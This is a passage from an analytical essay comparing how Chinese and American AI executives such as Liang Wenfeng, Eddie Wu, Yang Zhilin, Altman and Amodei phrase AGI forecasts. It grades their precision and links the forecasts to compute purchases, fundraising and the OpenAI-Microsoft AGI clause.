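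The argument is plausible, but it supports the order better as a plan than as a forecast. Liang called the order ideal from DeepSeek's point of view and said that other people's roadmaps were neither right nor wrong. DeepSeek is short of chips, so an order that requires little of its researchers suits it. A robot maker with thousands of machines already collecting data might sensibly reverse the order. If that company succeeded first, the order would be wrong as a prediction, even if it had been the best plan for DeepSeek.

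In one exchange in the leaked text, an investor asks why Liang would solve continual learning first and then move on to "general intelligence", as if that were a separate step. Liang replies that building general intelligence by hand would be tiring and would take a lot of data and labor. He had made almost the same complaint about robots in his opening talk. Most likely, software transcribed "embodied" as "general" and the mistake carried over into the English translation. The exchange is therefore poor evidence that he expects AGI to arrive separately, after continual learning.

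### Gradual but non-linear

Liang called the stage of self-improvement a "singularity" and then partly withdrew the word. He said people use it out of habit, because early forecasters imagined a single point, whereas he expected a continuous and possibly rather long process. This is consistent with his remark that AGI has no critical point but is non-linear.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a laboratory makes one unit of progress this year, and better tools let it make 50% more each year than the year before. In the fifth year it makes about five units, but because the growth rate never changed, no single year is obviously the one in which AGI arrived.

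A date is hard to give because it depends on how quickly the pace of research grows. If AGI needs 30 units in total in the same example, the laboratory gets there in the seventh year if its pace grows by 50% a year, in the eleventh if it grows by 20%, and in the thirtieth if it does not grow at all. Someone who is confident that AI will speed up AI research, but does not know by how much, can therefore still be very unsure about the year.

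Liang did not make this argument himself when an investor asked in the meeting's chat how much longer AGI would take and whether Chinese hardware could catch up by then. According to the text on Gelonghui, he answered that Chinese models should roughly match foreign ones within one or two years, and perhaps during 2026. He added that this would not be AGI, because AGI would need to learn continually, and then moved on to hardware without giving a date for AGI.

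He may not have had one to give. He compared research on continual learning to a lucky dip (摸奖), which anyone can enter and nobody knows who will win. The work needs ideas more than chips or full-time staff, so DeepSeek could not speed it up much by spending more. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Tencent, had made a similar point at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing in January 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, Yao says that Chinese teams are confident of reproducing a method within months once someone has shown that it works. But people did not know how to do continual learning, or whether it could be done.

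Demis Hassabis also counts continual learning among the abilities that AI lacks, but he still gives 2030 as his date. A forecaster can estimate the probability of a discovery without knowing how anyone will make it. Liang's uncertainty explains why he would not promise a date, but he could have offered a rough guess, as he did in 2024.

### What Liang was willing to date

Liang gave time estimates much more readily for work that DeepSeek or its suppliers already knew how to do. These are his main estimates from the meeting. They all come from the leaked text, and the numbers are the least reliable part of it.

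| Event | Time given in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's next release | Around the end of June |
| Chinese models roughly match foreign ones | One to two years, perhaps in 2026 |
| Proof that the software for Chinese AI chips works well | Within a year |
| Chinese companies largely solve their shortage of high-quality training data | Within a year |
| DeepSeek starts training a much larger model | End of 2026 if things go well, otherwise 2027 |
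| China no longer short of AI chips | Probably within five years |

Liang gave the most detailed reasoning for his claim about chip software. Nvidia's advantage rests partly on CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI on its chips, and rival chips have long been hard to use without an equivalent. Liang thought this advantage was disappearing because AI can now write much of the replacement code, and a newer programming language, TileLang, lets engineers write the rest quickly. He also argued that Nvidia designed CUDA to work with its gaming cards, whereas new AI chips don't need that compatibility. Once people accepted that the replacement software worked, the remaining problem would be making enough chips.

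By May 2027, an outsider could check this by seeing whether Chinese laboratories train and run large models on Huawei's chips without unusual trouble. Liang had no comparable list of tasks for continual learning, a problem he said might need several technologies.

ChinaTalk's analysis of the leaked minutes observed that Liang did not sound like a man racing against time. Judging by the table, that seems slightly too strong, because he was in a hurry about the things that money could speed up. He wanted to spend the money from the funding round on chips within six months, if he could find enough of them, and he hoped to cut DeepSeek's lag behind American laboratories from a year or more to as little as three months.

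### Wu's three stages

Eddie Wu described his stages on September 24, 2025, at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event in Hangzhou. According to a guest column in ChinaTalk (2025), the speech was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. DeepSeek had been talking about AGI for two years by then, but it was a small laboratory, and large Chinese technology companies usually described AI as a practical tool for industry.

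Wu defined AGI as a system with general cognitive abilities like a person's, and said that achieving it "now appears inevitable", according to the English text in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). ChinaTalk's column translates the same phrase as "a certainty". Either way, he expressed great confidence but gave no date, so the statement gets a 1. He then called AGI a new beginning and said AI would go on to superintelligence (ASI), which he expected to improve itself. He said AGI would free people from 80% of routine work, and ASI could produce "super scientists" who solve problems in medicine, materials and energy.

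Wu divided the path to ASI into three stages. In the first, which he called the emergence of intelligence, AI learns from people. The internet had put most of humanity's written knowledge into digital form, and models trained on it learned to converse and then to reason. Wu said the models were now close to the level of the best people in many subjects, and mentioned the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

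In the second stage, autonomous action, AI assists people by acting for them. A person sets a goal, and the system breaks it into steps and uses software or physical devices to carry them out. Wu said the world was in this stage, but that agents were still at an early point and mostly handled short, standard tasks. Longer tasks would depend on agents' ability to write code, because an agent that can program can build whatever tool it lacks.

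In the third stage, self-iteration, AI surpasses people. Wu named two requirements for this stage. The first is raw data from the physical world. AI had improved fastest in writing, mathematics and code, where people had already put everything that matters into text, but elsewhere it worked from summaries. When a car company plans next year's model, for example, it relies on customer surveys and internal discussion, and an AI system that reads the surveys learns only what people thought to ask. Wu argued that a system with access to all the data from the cars could design a much better model. The second requirement is self-learning, in which AI models would build their own training systems, redesign their own architecture and adjust themselves after every interaction, until they became an early form of ASI.

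Only the third stage in Wu's speech was a prediction, because he described the first two as already reached. This weakens the speech as a forecast. AI had also already reached the first two of Liang's five steps when he described them, but the other three were still ahead.

It is also unclear where AGI belongs in Wu's sequence of stages, so the sequence does not establish whether AGI has arrived. At Apsara, Wu called better coding a necessary step towards AGI, which suggests that AGI comes late in the second stage or afterwards. Six weeks later, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, his three stages were intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI, according to Zhang's (2025) report for the news site TMTPost. If the middle stage was the same as before, the world had already entered the AGI stage. Wu may have changed his mind or simplified his terms for a different audience.

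The year 2032 appears in Wu's speech as part of an energy forecast: he expected Alibaba Cloud's data centers to use ten times as much energy that year as in 2022. He also said that the company was spending RMB 380 billion (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years and planned to spend more. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reported the roadmap and the energy figure one after the other, and Wu also said that investment on this scale would help "welcome the era of ASI". Readers could easily mistake 2032 for his forecast of roughly when superintelligence would arrive.

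He did not say so, and the figure does not imply it. A tenfold increase over ten years is about 26% a year. He was counting from 2022, so part of the increase had already happened when he spoke. Growth at that rate would make sense for a cloud company that expected AI to be very popular, whether or not superintelligence followed.

Wu and Liang both expect AI to improve itself, but they disagree about what has to happen first. Wu thinks AI must connect to the physical world and learn from its raw data before it can surpass people. Liang thinks AI can improve itself first and deal with the physical world afterwards. He told investors that "world models", systems that learn how physical environments behave, were not important at the current stage. These views only partly conflict, since a car can send data to a model without a robot. Each man's order also suits his company's business. Alibaba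 sells cloud services to the factories and shops that produce such data, and DeepSeek has few people and wants to avoid hardware work. These interests are a reason to examine both arguments closely, but they do not show that either man is insincere.

### Yang's levels

Yang Zhilin gave two long interviews in early 2024, less than a year after he founded Moonshot AI. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* translates one of them, in which he divided the technology of AGI into three levels. These levels classify the technology, so a model does not move from one to the next as it gets smarter.

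The bottom level is the recipe of training ever larger models to predict the next word or word fragment. Every laboratory uses it, and Yang thought OpenAI was ahead only because it had invested earlier. The middle level consists of two unsolved problems. A model needs a single way to represent everything, including a three-dimensional scene or all the files on a hard drive, much as a computer represents everything in zeros and ones. It also needs a way to keep improving when it runs out of human data. Yang compared current AI to a box with a power cable and a data cable, and said the next generation would have to work with the data cable unplugged. The top level consists of the abilities that users notice, such as planning, working as an agent and handling very long documents.

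In the other interview, with Tencent News, Yang treated the two problems of the middle level as milestones. According to the translation in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, he expected to see both a unified world model and AI that improves without human data in "two to three years, possibly faster". Asked what the world would look like in three years, he said, "There will be some degree of AGI." He said AI would be able to do many of the things that people were doing then, and might do them better.

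Yang's prediction gets a 4 for its date, early 2027, though he gave no probability and "some degree" leaves almost no way for it to fail. By his own description it has arguably come true already. His milestones are a better test, and they look likely to be late. At AGI-Next in January 2026, Tang Jie, the chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu, was still asking how to unify what a model sees, hears and reads, and said that models could not yet learn continuously well enough. Four months later Liang told his investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data. A leading laboratory would be unlikely to use its best people that way if its models no longer needed people to supply their data.

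The order of Yang's levels has not held up perfectly either. He told Tencent News that reasoning and agents would come from solving the two problems in the middle, but both became useful while neither problem was fully solved. Yang could reply that a partial solution was enough. He had said in the first interview that data for mathematics and code was relatively easy to generate, and by November 2024 he expected the next gains to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its own scored attempts. Reasoning models and coding agents came largely from that method. So he correctly identified what the next level would need but overestimated how much of it was necessary.

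In 2024 he also thought that 2025 and 2026 might be when models start to do most of their computing on data they have generated themselves. He said that in 50 years AGI would be a commodity no different from electricity. Because that forecast is about prices and competition, we can infer from it only that he expected AGI to exist well before 2074.

The phrase "some degree of AGI" suggests that Yang, like Liang, does not think of AGI as arriving on a single day. When Tencent News asked which question about the industry he would most like answered, he said he did not know what the upper limit of AGI was. He compared his first year at Moonshot to driving towards an unbroken line of snow-capped mountains without knowing what was in them. Someone who thinks this way can still say how far he expects to get in three years, as Yang did, but has no endpoint to put a date on.

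Yang Zhilin's talk at AGI-Next in January 2026 was mostly technical. He argued that stronger agents would come from improving both how much a model learns from each piece of text and how well it handles long contexts. Moonshot had doubled the first with a new training method, and its Kimi K2 model could take two or three hundred steps with software tools in a single task. He said work on AGI should continue because abandoning it would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilization. ChinaTalk's account gives no date for AGI, but it condenses the talk into a few paragraphs, so the omission is only weak evidence that he had stopped giving dates.

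Yang and Liang see the same weakness in current models but propose different remedies. In 2024, Yang hoped to give a model enough memory for text to read its entire history with a user, and he said that with a context of a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) "today's problems will cease to be problems". Liang thinks that nobody can supply all the context, so the model has to learn as it works. Yang also told the conference that future models would need more taste, while Liang told his investors that AI already had enough taste and lacked only the ability to keep learning.

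The table gives the three men's claims about AGI and superintelligence, with a dash for a milestone narrower than either.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Time given | Grade | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, May 2023 | DeepSeek will work on AGI | None | 0 | Cannot fail |
| Liang, July 2024 | AGI | "Two, five, or ten years"; in our lifetimes | 3 | Not due |
| Liang, May 2026 | Continual learning, then self-improvement, then robots | None | 2 | Open |
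| Wu, Sept 2025 | AGI appears inevitable | None | 1 | Cannot fail on a set day |
| Wu, Sept 2025 | AI learns from people, then acts for them, then surpasses them | Second stage under way; none for the third | 2 | Open |
| Yang, early 2024 | Unified world model; AI that improves without human data | Two to three years | – | Due early 2027; looks late |
| Yang, early 2024 | "Some degree of AGI" | Three years | 4 | Due early 2027; arguably true already |

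### What an order can tell a listener

Suppose an adviser tells a government planning its university spending that AGI will arrive in 2030. If he is right, the government knows how long it has, but in 2028 it will have little idea whether the forecast is on track, because he has not said what should happen in the meantime. An adviser who repeated Liang's order of stages would be no help with the 2030 budget, but he could tell the government to look for a model that joins an office and has learned how the office works after two months. If one appeared, the government should expect AI research to speed up soon afterwards and capable household robots to come later. Better scores in mathematics or programming would matter less, since Liang thinks those abilities can reach a superhuman level without producing AGI.

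A predicted order also gives more information than its modest grade suggests. Liang's three remaining steps could come in six orders, and he picked one. Some of the other five are unlikely, but robots before self-improvement is a serious possibility, and many companies are betting on it.

His order would be wrong if household robots became common while people still did most of the work of designing AI, or if a laboratory built a model that could develop its own successor but could not remember last week's work. If continual learning arrived but made little difference to research, the order would still hold, but the reasoning behind it would be wrong. The most damaging result for Wu would be a system that outdoes human teams at designing cars, or at some other physical task, using only text that people have written. Superhuman mathematics does not count against him, because he had already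 set mathematics apart as a field that people have fully written down.

Either man could use vague boundaries between stages to defend a failed prediction, much as someone who gives a date can use a loose definition. For example, some agents keep notes on their work and read them the next day, which one person could call continual learning and another could call a long context with well-organized notes. If self-improving models appeared first, a defender of Liang could cite the notes as evidence that continual learning had come earlier after all. Liang could prevent this by describing a test in advance, and his example of the new employee is close to one.

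Delay cannot refute a prediction that gives only the order of stages. If nobody solves continual learning until 2050, Liang's sequence will still be as tenable as it was in May 2026. But OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and if it succeeds with models that still cannot learn on the job, Liang will have been wrong about which step comes first.

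## How large the difference is when like is compared with like

Altman's promise of an internal AGI by the end of 2026 differs sharply from Wu's remark that AGI is inevitable. Part of the contrast may come from the setting, since Altman was talking to a magazine reporter and Wu was giving a speech to customers. It is fairer to compare statements made on similar occasions, and three pairs are close enough to use: two keynote speeches, two panels from January 2026, and two conversations about money.

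Many of the grades depend on how words like "may" and "could" are read, so each statement below gets a lenient grade and a strict one. A lenient grader gives full credit for any year or range the speaker names. A strict grader reads "may" and "could" as claims about what is possible, which a missed date can't disprove, and ignores anything the speaker calls a hunch. The strict grader also counts a sequence of stages only if at least two are still ahead, because a single remaining stage can't arrive in the wrong order.

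### Two speeches

Wu spoke at Apsara in September 2025 and Altman at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Both gave prepared speeches about superintelligence to audiences they hoped to sell to. Altman said that more than 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week and that India was the fastest-growing market for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Outlook Business' *By 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity*.

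Altman said early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and a lenient grader would give that statement a 4. He also said data centers could hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028. He began that forecast with "If our predictions hold" and followed it with "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration", as quoted in Sharma's *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*. Nobody can measure the world's intellectual capacity, so outsiders could not check the forecast. A strict grader would give the speech a 1, the same grade as Amodei's "as early as 2026", because Altman named an early date and no latest one.

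The lenient grader gives Wu's three stages a 2. Wu said the world was already in the second stage, so the strict grader counts only his claim that AGI is inevitable and gives it a 1. In the text that Geopolitechs published, he gave numbers for other things, saying that token use was doubling every two to three months and that the world would invest more than $4 trillion in AI over five years. He also spoke of crossing a "singularity", after which technology would advance much faster, but did not say when.

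### Two panels

At Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, began by asking Amodei and Hassabis about their dates. She reminded Amodei that he had predicted a model at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027, and asked whether he stood by that. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he replied that it was hard to know exactly but that he didn't expect the date to be "that far off". He could easily see it taking a few years and found it very hard to see it taking longer. The lenient grader gives this a 4 and the strict grader a 3, since "a few years" is a loose limit.

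The moderator then reminded Hassabis of his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He said he was "still on the same kind of timeline", and both graders gave that answer a 4. She had supplied both men's dates, and they only had to agree or disagree.

The panel at AGI-Next, the Beijing conference, took place earlier the same month. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked who would lead a new paradigm if one emerged by 2027, whether agents could do one or two weeks of human work by 2026, and how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. He did not ask when AGI would arrive, and nobody offered a date for it.

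Yang Qiang, a professor known for training AI on data held by many separate parties, came closest. He divided the development of agents into four stages according to whether people or the AI set the goals and make the plans. He placed today's agents in the first stage, where people do both, and said agents would become truly intelligent when they did both themselves. A lenient grader could give that a 2, but a strict one would give the panel a 0 because he was describing agents, not AGI.

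Of the three pairs, this is the weakest test of the Chinese leaders, because none of the three leaders was on the panel. Yang Zhilin gave a separate talk, and DeepSeek did not attend.

### Two conversations about money

Liang's meeting with investors has no exact American equivalent, but Amodei discussed a similar subject in public in February 2026. Patel asked him why Anthropic did not buy more computing power if AGI was so close. Amodei answered that a company that buys for a boom can go bankrupt if its timing is off by just a year, as Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*. The lenient grader counts his hunch of one to three years from the same interview and gives a 4, while the strict grader counts only the ten-year forecast and gives a 3.

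Both graders give Liang's order of stages a 2, because three of his five steps had not yet happened. The comparison slightly favors Amodei, since a podcast host can press for a number in a way that investors hoping for a share of the company may not. But the investors asked Liang about timing more than once.

| Occasion | Speaker | Lenient grade | Strict grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Altman, India | 4 | 1 |
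| | Wu, Apsara | 2 | 1 |
| Panels | Amodei, Davos | 4 | 3 |
| | Hassabis, Davos | 4 | 4 |
| | AGI-Next panelists | 2 | 0 |
| Money | Amodei, podcast | 4 | 3 |
| | Liang, investor meeting | 2 | 2 |

With lenient grading, the Americans name a year or a narrow range in all three pairs, while the Chinese speakers describe a sequence of stages. With strict grading, the difference disappears for the speeches and shrinks to one grade for the conversations about money. It stays large only for the panels, where one moderator asked for dates and the other did not. The difference is real but modest, and it depends heavily on how much credit to give a forecast hedged with "may".

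The choice of year matters as much as the choice of grader. Liang's July 2024 estimate of "two, five, or ten years" gets a 3, while Altman's December 2024 remark that AGI would come sooner than most people thought gets a 1. Comparing those two statements would suggest that Chinese leaders are more specific.

### What could exaggerate the gap

Liang rarely speaks in public. By January 2025 he had given only two media interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Altman gives interviews constantly, and this alone can make him seem more willing to name a date. Suppose two leaders are equally willing to name a year and each does so in one conversation out of five. A leader with three conversations on record has a 49% chance of having named a year at least once, while a leader with thirty is almost certain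 to have done so. Readers who remember each leader's boldest statement will think the second leader is much more precise.

Liang also has a new reason for caution. DeepSeek told prospective investors in July 2026 that it was suspending its second funding round, days after remarks attributed to him about competition between American and Chinese AI went viral, as Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

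Translation can change a grade without anyone noticing. At AGI-Next, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated when an AI system's memory would make it feel like an old friend. In the Geopolitechs version, he says this is still "about a year away". In ChinaTalk's translation, he thinks it will take "at least a year". The first gives an approximate date and the second only the earliest one. If the sentence were about AGI, the translator's choice could change its grade from a 4 to a 1.

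News reports often omit hedges too. When Li asked Lin how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world within three to five years, Lin said 20% and called that optimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives his estimate as less than 20%. It also presents three to five years as Yao Shunyu's timeframe for China to catch up, but the period came from Li's question.

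The same habit makes American leaders look more definite. Amodei said at Davos, "I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from models that do most or maybe all of a software engineer's work. Kahn (2026) wrote in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Amodei told a Davos audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. If Kahn was summarizing that remark, he dropped "I don't know" and "might" and turned "most, maybe all" into "all", but Amodei may have been blunter elsewhere in Davos that week.

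Six people also can't represent two countries, and this selection could understate the gap. In *Topology of "China AI"*, the writer afraw interviewed an anonymous engineer at one of China's largest technology companies. The engineer could name perhaps one person in the Chinese industry who was genuinely committed to AGI, Liang. If this is roughly right, the three Chinese leaders here talk about AGI far more than a typical Chinese technology executive, and a random sample might show a bigger difference. But this is one engineer's opinion, and Wu gave his speech on superintelligence around the same time.

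### Exceptions

Lin is a good counterexample to the idea that Chinese AI leaders avoid numbers, because he gave a probability, a period and an event that outsiders could more or less check. He also recalled that in 2021, colleagues on Alibaba's chip team asked him what AI model architecture would look like in three years, because a new chip takes about that long to develop. He didn't dare to answer and told them he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The architecture turned out not to change, and he regretted the missed opportunity.

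Tang Jie of Zhipu was bolder about the near future. He told the panel that he was very confident of major new paradigms in 2026, and in his keynote he listed continual learning among his goals for that year. Four months later, Liang refused to give a date for the same step. Tang said that continual learning, combined with a new model architecture, might make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans". Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was more cautious. He told reporters in September 2025 that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 but that full superintelligence by then was unlikely.

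Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, said at a conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. The precision scale understates how specific this prediction was. Li scores a 1 because he set no latest date, but he would be clearly wrong if AGI arrived in 2030. He was also openly disagreeing with people who expected AGI within two to five years.

Mars Xue is vice president of MiniMax, the Shanghai company that Yan Junjie founded. Xue (2026) told the Shanghai Forum that AI develops through five levels: conversation, reasoning, agents, innovation and finally running a complex organization. He gave dates for the levels AI had already reached but not for those ahead. He did expect AI to speed up its own improvement at office work within one to two years, as he thought it already had in coding.

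Xue's levels are almost the same as a list that OpenAI began using in 2024, which runs from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to organizations. Describing AGI as a series of levels is therefore not particularly Chinese, though the American leaders tend to give a year as well.

Some AI leaders question claims of reaching AGI, the dates predicted for it, or the term itself. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in a podcast interview in February 2025 that companies declaring their own AGI milestones were doing "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He would rather see whether the world economy started growing at 10% a year. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 to start his own company, rejects the premise behind most of the dates. Kahn reported that LeCun said at Davos that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, because they can't predict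 the consequences of actions in the physical world. Altman has called AGI a term of little use, though he has continued to give dates for it.

Hassabis is a partial exception as well. In January 2026, in the same week that he stood by his 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, he said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that it was five to ten years away. That range, 2031 to 2036, begins just after his other forecast ends.

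### Do Chinese leaders expect AGI later?

Even if Chinese leaders expect AGI to take longer, that would not fully explain the remaining gap, since someone who expects AGI in 2045 can still name that year. Their few dated statements don't suggest especially long waits either. Yang expected some degree of AGI by 2027, and the shortest of Liang's three numbers was two years. Only Robin Li's "more than ten years" clearly suggests a longer wait.

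The best-known evidence about regional beliefs points the other way. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About a fifth of those contacted, 352 researchers, took part. They estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance of this within 30 years (by 2046), while those with undergraduate degrees from North America gave the same chance within 74 years (by 2090). For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years.

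The regional groups were much smaller than the full sample of 352, so the gap of more than forty years between them is uncertain. The researchers' answers also depended heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast rose from 45 years to more than 120, although the two events are nearly the same. They also grouped researchers by where they had studied, so someone who graduated in Beijing and then spent ten years at Google in California counts as Asian.

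The survey is also old. In the much larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast for all regions had moved up to 2047, almost exactly the date the Asian group had predicted seven years earlier. North American researchers may have since moved their forecasts earlier to match, in which case little of the regional gap would remain.

Even a current survey would be weak evidence about Liang or Altman. People who start companies to build AGI differ from typical researchers. They see unreleased models, have money at stake, and in many cases started their companies because they expected AGI unusually soon. Most importantly, survey participants give a number because they are asked for one, so a survey can measure what researchers believe but not whether a chief executive with the same belief would volunteer a date on stage.

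### Less compute and less control

Lin estimated that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. He said the Americans put a great deal of it into research on the next generation of models, while Chinese teams used most of theirs to serve existing customers. A Chinese leader in that position, whose researchers by Yao's account prefer proven methods, might reasonably feel that the date of AGI depends on American discoveries and on export controls, over which he has no power.

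The chip shortage would explain why a Chinese leader might not promise that his own company will build AGI by 2030, but not why he wouldn't predict that somebody will. If the shortage were the reason, leaders with more chips should also be more willing to give dates, but among the three Chinese leaders the pattern is closer to the reverse. Wu runs China's largest cloud business and has never named a year, while Yang gave three years when his startup was less than a year old. Liang gave a date for the end of the shortage, and he says the step he would not date needs very few chips.

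Amodei faces some of the same uncertainty on a larger scale. At Davos he listed chips, chip manufacturing and the time it takes to train a model among the things AI can't simply speed up. He still gave a forecast, but concluded that it could be off by a few years.

### A gradual process

Several Chinese speakers think AGI will arrive gradually. Yao told the AGI-Next panel that self-learning was already happening and looked like "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap", in ChinaTalk's translation. Lin said that even ChatGPT had felt like linear progress to people who build models, although it shocked the public. Xue called AGI a gradual development process, and Liang said it has no critical point.

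If gradualism explains the missing dates, people who hold that view should still be willing to date particular milestones, since those arrive at a definite time. Speakers at AGI-Next were willing to do so. Lin, for example, thought AI might solve tasks confined to a screen within the year, and that the excitement over the following three to five years would come from combining agents with robots. So gradualism probably explains part of what Chinese researchers say about AGI in public.

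The view that AGI will arrive gradually does much less to explain the difference between the countries. Altman also holds that view, but he gave a date for the automated researcher instead. Liang gave no date for continual learning because, he said, nobody knows how to solve it, and that reason would apply equally if AGI arrived suddenly.

None of the three explanations fits the change since 2024 very well. Liang and Yang both gave a time for AGI that year, when their models were far weaker and export controls already restricted their supply of chips. By May 2026 Liang had a clearer roadmap but gave no date. His audience had changed, as he was raising outside money for the first time, according to The Low Down. But Yang already had outside investors when he said "three years", so investors can't be the whole explanation.

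## How dates enter American fundraising

An AI company has to order computing power long before its customers pay for it, so a predicted year for powerful AI matters to its finances even if no investor asks about it. Customers should pay far more once the technology arrives, so the company can use the predicted year to forecast its revenue and estimate how many data centers it will need. Because those take a year or two to build or reserve, the company has to raise the money now.

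### From a year to an order for chips

Amodei answered with an example when Patel asked him in February 2026 why Anthropic did not buy more compute. In Patel's transcript, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he started from annualized revenue of about $10 billion, which had been growing roughly tenfold a year. (Annualized revenue scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so it is well above the year's actual total when sales are rising fast.) Another year of tenfold growth would bring it to $100 billion by the end of 2026, and a second would bring it to $1 trillion. If he assumed that growth would continue, he could order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. He put the total at $5 trillion because the commitment would last five years.

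If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, no hedge on earth could stop Anthropic from going bankrupt. It would owe $200 billion a year more than it earned, even before paying its staff. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That would cover the gap for about eight months.

A shortfall of a fifth is also one of the milder errors. Amodei mentioned two others, fivefold growth instead of tenfold and growth that comes a year late. Based on his starting figures, both would cause larger shortfalls.

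| What happens after the order | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Gap against $1 trillion of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows tenfold each year | $1 trillion | None |
| Revenue falls a fifth short | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Revenue grows fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| The second tenfold rise comes a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

He made the same point about powerful AI itself. A company that had committed to buying $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027 would go bankrupt, he said, if the "country of geniuses" did not arrive until mid-2028. A one-year error is small for an AGI forecast, and Hassabis gives his own forecast a margin of a year either way.

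Parekh reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion annualized. That is well above the tenfold curve, which would have reached only about $42 billion by the middle of that quarter. But revenue was up 45% from the previous quarter, a rate of a little over fourfold a year. If that rate continues, revenue will reach about $430 billion a year at the end of 2027. Had Amodei ordered the trillion dollars of compute, Anthropic would be heading for bankruptcy, even though it beat his curve for most of the first year.

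### Buying for a later year

Amodei told Patel that his hunch of one to two years, or maybe one to three, was "more like a 50/50 thing". A sincere forecast like that can still be a bad basis for a purchase.

Suppose a chief executive gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 75% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2029. If she buys as though it will arrive in 2027, she has an even chance of ruining the company. If her board will accept only a 10% risk of ruin, she has to buy for 2029 instead. If powerful AI comes earlier, she loses some sales but can recover.

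Revenue adds a second delay. Amodei thought the trillions in revenue might start to arrive one or two years after powerful AI, or possibly five, though he was skeptical it would take that long. He therefore has to time his purchases to when customers pay, which could be years after the technology works.

Even three years, the slow end of the hunch, seemed to Patel to call for $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei replied with an estimate for the whole industry, which he said was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centers in 2026 and tripling that each year. That would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, this would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He declined to give figures for Anthropic. Patel thought this caution would suit someone who expected AI to need ten years to generate trillions of dollars. Amodei disagreed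 and said he found it hard to see how AI would not bring in trillions in revenue before 2030.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since disclosed compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, about a sixth of the $5 trillion in Amodei's example. That fits his remark to Patel that the company would end up supporting revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars, not trillions. The commitments are better evidence of his working forecast than the hunch is, because misjudging them could ruin the company, not just embarrass him slightly.

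A company's orders also reflect how much it can borrow and how many chips suppliers can make. Ma reported that Alphabet planned to spend up to $185 billion on capital projects in 2026. Hassabis, now its chief scientist, expects AGI later than Amodei expects powerful AI. Alphabet can spend more on a later forecast because its other businesses could cover the losses if the forecast is wrong. Comparing one company's orders from year to year is therefore more informative than comparing the orders of two companies.

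### AGI as a contract term

OpenAI's deal with Microsoft once tied money to the arrival of AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from then on. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened, but the definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars.

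A later agreement defined AGI by profit. In December 2024 The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given to investors, that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, predicting a date for AGI would have meant predicting when OpenAI's systems could make that much profit. A system that made great scientific discoveries but little money would not have qualified.

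The two companies changed the terms in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, as Microsoft (2025) explained in announcing the deal. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 whether or not AGI came first. Three things still depended on the panel:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it could spread the payments over a longer period.
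- Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

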